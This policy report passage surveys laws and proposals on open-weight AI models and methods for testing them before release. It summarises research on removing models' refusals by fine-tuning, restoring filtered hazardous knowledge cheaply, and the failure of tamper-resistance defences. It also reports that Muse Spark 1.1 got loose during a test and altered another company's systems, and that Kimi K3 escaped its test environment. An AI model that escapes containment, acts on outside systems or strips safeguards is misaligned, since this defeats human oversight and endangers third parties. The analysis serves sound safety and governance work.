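The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act faster. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or use of a model by a frontier developer if that activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. The Secretary might therefore have to show only that a qualifying risk exists now, not that a disaster is about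 to happen.

An order like this could stop an open release as late as the night before. After the release, it would still bind the developer, but it doesn't seem to cover Hugging Face or a company that only runs a copy, since neither trained the model. The order would be most useful for open weights in the few weeks between the final tests and publication.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and let the government block certain unsafe models. A developer could challenge a block in federal court. That right would help the bill survive a free-speech challenge if courts decide that weights are speech.

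According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. Open-weight developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so extending the duty to published models would amount to a ban on publishing them. If the duty covered only systems that the company runs itself, an open developer could comply easily but would still be unable to shut down the most dangerous copies, which other people run.

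California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. In the final text, this requirement covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, not downloaded copies. Open-weight developers could therefore have complied, but the requirement would have provided no way to stop a model whose weights were already public.

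### What people who modify a model owe

SB 1047 had the most detailed rules on derivatives. A covered derivative could be an exact copy of a covered model, a fine-tuned version, or a copy combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model.

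Below those levels, the original developer kept part of the responsibility. If a third party removed the safeguards from a covered open model, a court might have asked whether the developer should have foreseen it, and by 2024 the answer was very likely yes. The Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) counts developer liability among the bill's most controversial provisions, and three later state bills, including SB 53 and RAISE, dropped it. Holding developers liable for foreseeable risks they create is fair, but it could also make publishing any covered model too risky for a company with something to lose.

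Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten thousand times the computation needed to remove a model's refusals. MIRI's treaty would ban further training at a much lower threshold.

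The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should document a model, but it doesn't measure danger, because modifications that use little compute can greatly affect a model's safety. It also has the same gap as MIRI's limit, since several developers could modify a model in turn and each stay below the threshold.

European users can also take on legal duties without changing a model's weights. Some developers forbid the use of their open models in the EU to avoid its rules. Under the guidelines, an EU company that builds such a model into a product and sells it anyway counts as the model's provider. A small business could then have to document a training run it knows nothing about.

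American law is less clear about developers who modify someone else's model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the compute used in the original training run plus any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a hospital fine-tunes it with another 10²⁰ FLOP. On a literal reading, the hospital has produced a model whose total compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, and it may have become a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would then require it to publish a report, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

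The narrower reading seems better. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the hospital used almost none. Lawmakers also surely didn't want a report from everyone who fine-tunes a big model. But a hospital's lawyers would prefer the rules to be explicit about this. Regulators would have a good opportunity to clarify it when they define substantial modifications, which they would have to do within 180 days of the Act's passage.

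Other proposals could affect modifiers more directly. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a customer fine-tunes an open model and the modified model hacks a bank, a court would have to decide whether it is still the original developer's model. The same question arises under two bills on AI hacking described by Crowell & Moring, which would allow lawsuits against both the operators and the developers of AI agents.

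A separate bill proposed by Senator Mark Warner, also called the SAFE AI Act, would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. A program for removing a model's refusals would be an obvious target, even if its author never modified a model. But safety researchers write the same kind of program to test how well safeguards work. A ban that depended on purpose would protect them only if prosecutors believed their stated purpose.

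### Whether research is exempt

The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A European lab can therefore train a model and write papers about it without taking on a commercial developer's duties.

Publishing the weights makes the research exemption harder to claim. A public download can count as placing a model on the market, and once anyone can use the model for anything, it's hard to argue that it exists solely for research. The lab could limit its licence to research, but the model would then no longer qualify as open source under the Commission's guidelines. A university that wants the widest reuse therefore has to rely on the open-source exemption, which isn't available for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though few universities can afford a training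 run that large.

In the United States, the first version of the RAISE Act to pass the legislature exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. The July FRONTIER Act's definitions have no academic exemption, but they don't count giving a model to outsiders as "deploying" it if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This would protect a private safety test before release, but not a public release meant to help researchers.

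None of these American measures would control the publication of methods as MIRI's Article VIII would, but some would restrict the research itself. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. In this report's terms, it could impose a capability cap or a training-compute cap. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

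Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. These rules make sense for a company that runs the research on its own chips. They would be much harder to apply if the company published a model that could do such research, because the company could follow the rules in its own work while thousands of other people used the model for theirs.

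The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research and to access secured systems without permission. Some models can already do both to some degree, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how strong the listed abilities must be and whether a model must have all of them.

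### The federal review and open weights

The Trump administration's voluntary review programme for advanced models apparently excludes all open-weight models. Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown professor writing for Tech Policy Press, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks they won more than they should have.

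MacCarthy uses Meta's models as an example. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test that an outside contractor had misconfigured, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse it from the testing that the older model needed. He also points to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Security researchers say it escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

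Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. That's true, though a closed provider has a chance to catch them. A stronger reason to test open models is that a test can measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and the developer can decide not to publish it if the results are bad. The review would inform that decision, even if it couldn't guarantee how people would use the model afterwards.

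MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He argues that bad actors would need Hugging Face to get a banned model or a cloud company to run it, and American law can reach both. This argument works fairly well for Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so few people could run it at home. It works badly for models small enough to run on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that some underground use would continue, as it does with other bans, and sees foreign companies and data centres as the harder problem. He proposes cooperation with China to address it, with access to the American market as leverage.

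The White House accord of September 2026 only partly fills the gap. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. An auditor could examine a model before Meta publishes it. But the accord is voluntary and doesn't cover companies that haven't signed it.

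Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Congress would need to be careful about copying the exclusion for open weights. A statute that required approval to sell access to a model, but not to give away its weights, would push developers towards open release, which nobody can reverse.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It could coexist with a licensing law, since the government could promote the open models that are approved. But officials who want American models to replace Chinese ones quickly will be impatient with a slow approval process.

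### China's rules

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop or study generative AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China.

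The Measures therefore focus on the service. A company that runs a chatbot has to deal with the regulators, but the Measures don't require a separate licence to post weights. They also largely don't cover a foreign user who downloads a Chinese model and runs it abroad. This has suited China's open developers, who can build an international following without facing a release control like the one in the MONITOR Act.

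China's support for open models may not last. The Wire China reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and that it took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard within a day. The next day, President Xi told a conference in Shanghai to seize the "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI. The article argues that limits on open models may now be necessary. Together with the proposed export controls mentioned earlier, this suggests that Beijing wants to be able to either support or restrict open models. Chinese limits on these models would also affect American developers if Washington adopted the reported plan to tie US releases to the level of Chinese models.

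### The measures compared

A dash marks a question that the discussion above doesn't answer.

| Measure | Models covered | Open weights exempt? | Before publication | Power to block | Duties of modifiers | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose; heavier duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Partly, below systemic risk | Documentation; above 10²⁵, notice and risk tests | Yes, including withdrawal | Generally only above a third of original training compute | Exempt if research is the sole purpose |
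| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | No | Public report, by release at the latest | No | Unclear for small changes | No general exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | — | Transparency duties | — | — | University exemption in the first version passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | — | Transparency duties and safety framework | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Above 10²⁶ | None in the definitions or reporting duties | Public report, by release at the latest | Emergency order | Unclear for small changes | Sharing for evaluation isn't deployment |
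| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Frontier models | — | Independent evaluation | Yes | — | Audits of recursive self-improvement |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | — | Government approval | Yes | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Frontier models | — | Government tests and standards | Yes | Liability may depend on whose model it is | Possible limits on inputs and automation |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | American open models, which it promotes | Not applicable | — | — | — | — |
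| Federal voluntary review | Advanced closed models | Apparently | Nothing for open weights | No formal power, but export controls are a threat | — | — |
| China's Interim Measures | Public AI services in mainland China | No separate licence for weights | Assessment and registration for some services | Over services | Depends on offering a public service | Exempt if not offered to the public |

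## Testing a model before its weights are published

Any rule that permits some open releases and forbids others requires testing each model before publication. The result depends on which version of the model the developer tests.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

The simplest test is to send harmful requests to the finished model and count how many it refuses. Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 comes from this kind of test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had estimated the harm from other recent open releases in the same way. They object that a determined attacker won't use the version the developer tested.

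A refusal rate measures a model's behavior, not its knowledge. A model learns biology, chemistry and programming before post-training teaches it to refuse requests, so removing the refusals, as in the $200 experiment on Llama 2-Chat, leaves that knowledge intact. Many attackers don't have to remove the refusals themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

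Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering, so far without much success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. Every model's harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, including those of five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

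Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier defences. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but when other researchers attack them, the best hold for only several hundred. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a developer's own durability figure until somebody else has tried to break the safeguard.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might make it more likely to answer dangerous questions. Özcan and colleagues note in *Beyond the Binary* that standard evaluations often miss such changes.

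Toh and Jain conclude that a regulator learns little from testing a base model about its derivatives, which nobody has to test before people use them. That's right for tests of whether the model refuses requests, but a regulator can learn more from testing what the model is able to do. If a skilled team spends a lot of money trying to make a model good at something dangerous and fails, most derivatives probably won't be good at it either.

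### Testing the most harmful version

The alternative is for the developer to attack its own model before release. In symbols, it wants to know

W(b) = the highest value of C(m), over every modification m that costs at most b

Here C(m) is the modified model's score on some dangerous ability, and b is the attacker's budget. $200 pays for little more than removing the model's refusals, while a million dollars also pays for a lot of training in virology or hacking. Nobody can try every modification, so the developer's best attempt gives only a lower bound on W, and a low-effort attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

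The developer then compares the result with models people can already use. The difference is the release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model is High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

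Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below OpenAI's "High" threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

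They compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone could get from o3 with a jailbreak.

| Test of the modified gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
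| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
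| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. Even then, it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in lab protocols. The extra training in hacking made almost no difference. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, and it had already been trained extensively in skills like these. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might accept so many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live system would attract attention.

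OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. The company published the weights.

### What the gpt-oss test leaves uncertain

Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with, so in the notation above they compared W for their own model with C for the others. This probably made the release look more harmful, relative to what was already available, than it was. The mismatch has no bearing on how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms.

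Other weaknesses in the testing could have made gpt-oss look too safe. The hacking version was trained on only 264 practice challenges and no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from the original training data, and the team didn't try to put it back. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and a good score on questions about lab work doesn't prove that a novice could do the work. Still, the team used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could have matched in 2025. The study seems to be a fairly strong test of what an ordinary criminal could do within a few months of release.

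Özcan and colleagues instead criticize OpenAI's standard as "a moving target", tied to the company's own framework and applied without outside oversight. SecureBio, an outside group, helped run the biology tests, which partly answers this criticism. But OpenAI chose the threshold, interpreted the results and made the decision.

Other developers did less. In a July 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. They added that Meta had published no assessment of its latest open models against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had a framework for screening users' inputs but did no further testing of capabilities. One company's careful testing protects people less if another publishes an equally capable model without it.

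Relying on marginal risk can also let small increases add up. Suppose each new open model scores four points higher than the last on a biology test, and each developer calls four points marginal. After five releases, the best public model has gained twenty points, and no developer has had a reason to stop. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

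An absolute limit, as in the July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, has the opposite fault because it can count against a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Such a limit is most useful for judging the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

If refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge is still in the model, a developer could try not to teach the model that knowledge. Researchers judge such a safeguard by its tamper resistance, which is how well it survives later changes to the weights. They usually measure this by how much further training it takes to restore the missing ability.

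*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the most strictly filtered model, they discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. A more selective filter, which used a small model to recheck some of the flagged documents, took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

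The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did much worse on questions about subjects close to biological weapons, and no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, without seeing the list of choices.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model for its own purposes would therefore be much less likely to undo the protection by accident.

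Filtering has a serious gap, however. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. An attacker could supply such passages through a search tool. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it made the models worse at using these passages. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the material, a person could find it without the model. That limits the harm, though a model might still help someone understand what they found.

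Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost anything. If so, the ability to hack would be hard to filter out. The modified gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because its general skills were weak, and a developer can't remove general skills without ruining the model for ordinary programming.

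Filtering out only some of the training text on a subject may do little to limit what a model learns about it. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no substantial difference in biology.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak for their size, and the tests were multiple-choice. The benefit of filtering might be larger or smaller in a model that can plan experiments and use tools. Even with "no loss of unrelated ability," a filtered model would be less useful to legitimate users such as a virologist who wanted an open model for vaccine research.

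### How much it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps isn't much training in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in chip time, and they treat it as roughly enough to restore the lost performance. By the usual rule of thumb, the run takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Someone could do nearly 800 times as much training on an existing model before having to report it under MIRI's draft treaty.

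O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than chips. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the dataset contains fairly harmless material. Collecting dangerous material would take more expertise. The argument is reasonable for text, but it holds only if the attacker can't find a ready-made collection.

The argument is much weaker for specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. This loss was greater in bigger models. But at 3 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, restoring the lost performance took only $47 to $79 of chip time. The missing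 sequences came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay experts to write anything. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already reported that attackers might recover excluded abilities through fine-tuning, or find traces of them in the model.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a stronger filter that removes individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their method did less damage than document filtering to the model's abilities in related subjects such as biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole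 documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned during its original training, not how much harder an attacker has to work to restore that knowledge. When Rathi and Radford tried to restore it by fine-tuning, their method was about ten times as resistant as a leading technique for making a finished model forget.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of them. The resulting model, with about 1 billion parameters, had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model on that kind of text. This was about twenty times the 0.10 million tokens needed by a model with filtering alone.

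Training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens still takes only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which costs roughly one cent at MIRI's price of a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. More encouragingly, the advantage over filtering grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at a billion. If the trend continued up to models the size of Kimi K3, it could become a real obstacle, but that is an extrapolation across a factor of more than 2,000 in size.

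### A challenge to the filtering results

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, doubt that the original experiment measured what it seemed to. They define tamper resistance by the time an attack takes:

τ = the first training step at which the model's error on the target task falls to ε or below

A lower ε means the attacker wants a more capable model. To guarantee that a model will resist for at least 1,000 steps, a developer has to show that τ is at least 1,000 for every attack the guarantee covers. Showing that the model lacks the dangerous information isn't enough. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple mathematical example that contains none of the information an attacker wants and still learns the task in a single step.

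Two sets of weights can give identical answers and yet learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues tested this on the published *Deep Ignorance* models by putting the weights into an equivalent form, which takes very little computation. The filtered model then learned its training questions about as quickly as the unfiltered one. They could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it looked more resistant than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the hazardous text. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

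Their own results are somewhat more favorable to filtering than that. On questions the models had not trained on, the filtered model rose from 45% to 54% after the change, but the unfiltered one scored 60%. The uncertainties are large, with only three runs of each kind, and the attacks lasted 293 steps instead of 10,000. The experiment shows that part of the apparent resistance came from the form of the weights, but it does not show how much of the rest would survive a longer attack.

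The theoretical point may matter more to a regulator than the numbers. Showing an inspector a clean dataset doesn't prove that a model will resist tampering. Someone has to attack the finished model, preferably with methods its developer didn't choose.

### How long a passed test stays valid

A good worst-case test can show that, on a certain date, a team with a stated budget could not push a model past a stated level with the methods it tried. It can also show how the model compares with others available at the time. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, and it may be enough to justify releasing a model that falls well short of the dangerous level. The result is harder to rely on when a model falls just short, because attacks on the same weights improve over time.

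For example, the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models did not change between August 2025 and October 2026, but a new attack method made the filtered model look considerably less resistant. Testing before release could not have included that method if nobody had thought of it yet.

Attacks also get cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $1 million when the developer runs its test, and the cost falls threefold a year, the rate MIRI uses for progress in training methods. The same attack would cost about $110,000 after two years and $37,000 after three. A group that the developer had dismissed as too poor could then afford it. Attackers may also get better training data, because newer models could write examples that once required a team of experts.

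New tools can make a model more capable without further training. Web browsing accounted for much of the improvement in the modified gpt-oss's biology scores. A later user could connect the same weights to a better search engine, laboratory software or a program that coordinates many copies of the model. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic tools and acknowledge that more elaborate ones might have brought out more ability.

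The comparison with other models becomes outdated even sooner. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them in its tests of gpt-oss, and Moonshot has since replaced K2 with K3. If a stronger open model is already available, an attacker has less reason to use gpt-oss, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss falls even as its absolute risk rises.

A company that hosts a closed model can repeat the test every few months and act on the result. An open developer has to leave a margin before release for attacks that don't exist yet, and nobody can reliably calculate how large that margin should be. If a later test shows the margin was too small, the remaining defences are outside the model. Özcan and colleagues, for example, recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

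## Sorting models into release tiers

Tiered release uses rules to decide how widely a developer may share a model. Someone has to set these rules, specifying which test results justify a public download, which justify only supervised use, and which justify neither. The riskier a model looks, the fewer people can get it and the more conditions they have to accept.

Toh and Jain trace the idea through three papers. In 2022, Shevlane proposed structured access. In 2023, Solaiman described release as a range from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights in between, and the developer giving up some control at each step. Later that year, Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and suggested staged release and gated access instead. All three papers were about choices a developer makes for its own model,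 whereas most of the newer designs give other people a say in the decision.

### Safety institutes as standard-setters

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting risk thresholds and documenting how to test for them, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. The institutes could also design tests with intelligence agencies, using classified data, and publish guidance that doesn't reveal it. Özcan and colleagues would prefer a formal international standard but think it would take too long.

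Özcan and colleagues want a common standard because developers currently decide for themselves how to release their models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous. But one company could keep a model closed while another released a similar one openly, and neither would break any rule.

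To justify a release, a developer would present a safety case, a format that the UK AI Security Institute uses. The developer makes a precise claim, such as that the model can't help a novice produce a nerve agent, then gives evidence for it and explains why the evidence is enough. For open weights, the claim would have to hold even after someone removed the model's refusals.

Most models would probably still qualify for public download. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get genetic and health data from dbGaP and UK Biobank. Other researchers could use a sandbox to experiment with the model without receiving its weights. If none of these options was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

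Özcan and colleagues put no numbers on these levels, so the institutes would have a lot of discretion. Experts can disagree even within one field, as in two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons that the paper compares. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that these couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. RAND focused on general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. But an institute that shared RAND's sense of urgency might withhold a model that another would open.

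### Three tiers and four axes

Toh and Jain name their tiers after what people would use the systems for.

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2: Exploration | Research, development and business | Broad at the bottom; registered and monitored users at the top | Possibly open at the bottom; gated or hosted at the top |
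| 3: Frontier | The most capable systems and highest-stakes work | Vetted organisations, with full records | Not publicly downloadable |

Toh and Jain place C_max, their ceiling on building and deployment, above Tier 3. An assessor gives each system below C_max a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four axes.

The capability axis uses training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. Compute can only set a minimum tier, because improved methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. The dangerous-ability tests matter most for the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.

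The autonomy axis has five levels. At level 0, a system only responds to prompts. At level 1, it uses tools with a person's confirmation, and at level 2, it carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. A system at level 3 or 4 is more likely to be placed in Tier 3.

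The domain axis raises the tier of systems for fields such as biological design, defence, aviation and financial markets. The last axis, usage and safety, combines the developer's stated purpose with evidence about how the system behaves, including whether its safeguards still work after hostile fine-tuning.

The highest axis decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A system's highest score determines its tier, so a system with scores of 1, 3, 1 and 2 goes into Tier 3. Averaging the scores would give 1.75 and hide the one property that worries the assessor. But under the highest-score rule, a system that falls just short of Tier 3 on all four axes stays in Tier 2, even if the combination is more dangerous than a single high score.

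Toh and Jain would prefer an independent evaluation body to certify the tiers, with an international organisation publishing the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. That would be better than letting developers classify their own models, but the body would have to apply a difficult rule, under which a system with removable safeguards gets the narrowest access its tier permits or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence.

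Hossain and colleagues got harmful answers from all 21 open-weight models they attacked, so nearly every open model would fail this test. If the body always chose to move them up, Tier 2 would have no open weights left and small teaching models would leave Tier 1. If it chose narrower access instead, the rule would change little for Tier 1, where Toh and Jain want systems to be as open as possible. The rule could distinguish between open models only if some had safeguards that lasted.

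### Stages that a developer sets for itself

Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, makes the opposite assumption in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, that refusals can be removed from every open model. It then asks what remains when they are gone.

The company tested both models itself and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what people could already get from downloadable open models, so the company published the weights. The decision was fairly easy, since neither model was at the frontier.

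For stronger models, Thinking Machines would widen access in stages. A small group might first use the model through an API, and then the public might use it under monitoring. Vetted defenders could fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported doing so.

In the hosted fine-tuning stage, customers choose their own data and training methods, but the provider keeps the weights and can end customers' access. This gives customers much of what they want from open weights, though not independence from the provider. Thinking Machines promotes the idea partly through its own service, Tinker, so it has an interest in recommending it. The company also admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

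### Open releases in return for antitrust protection

In the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose requiring some companies to publish weights in return for a safe harbor from antitrust law. Leading American AI companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models without facing claims of illegal collusion. Any company that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* describes this as an obligation, so a company couldn't keep the protection and stop publishing.

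Gupta, Fuller and Speer want releases to follow a schedule because businesses can't plan around occasional ones. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones had permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences.

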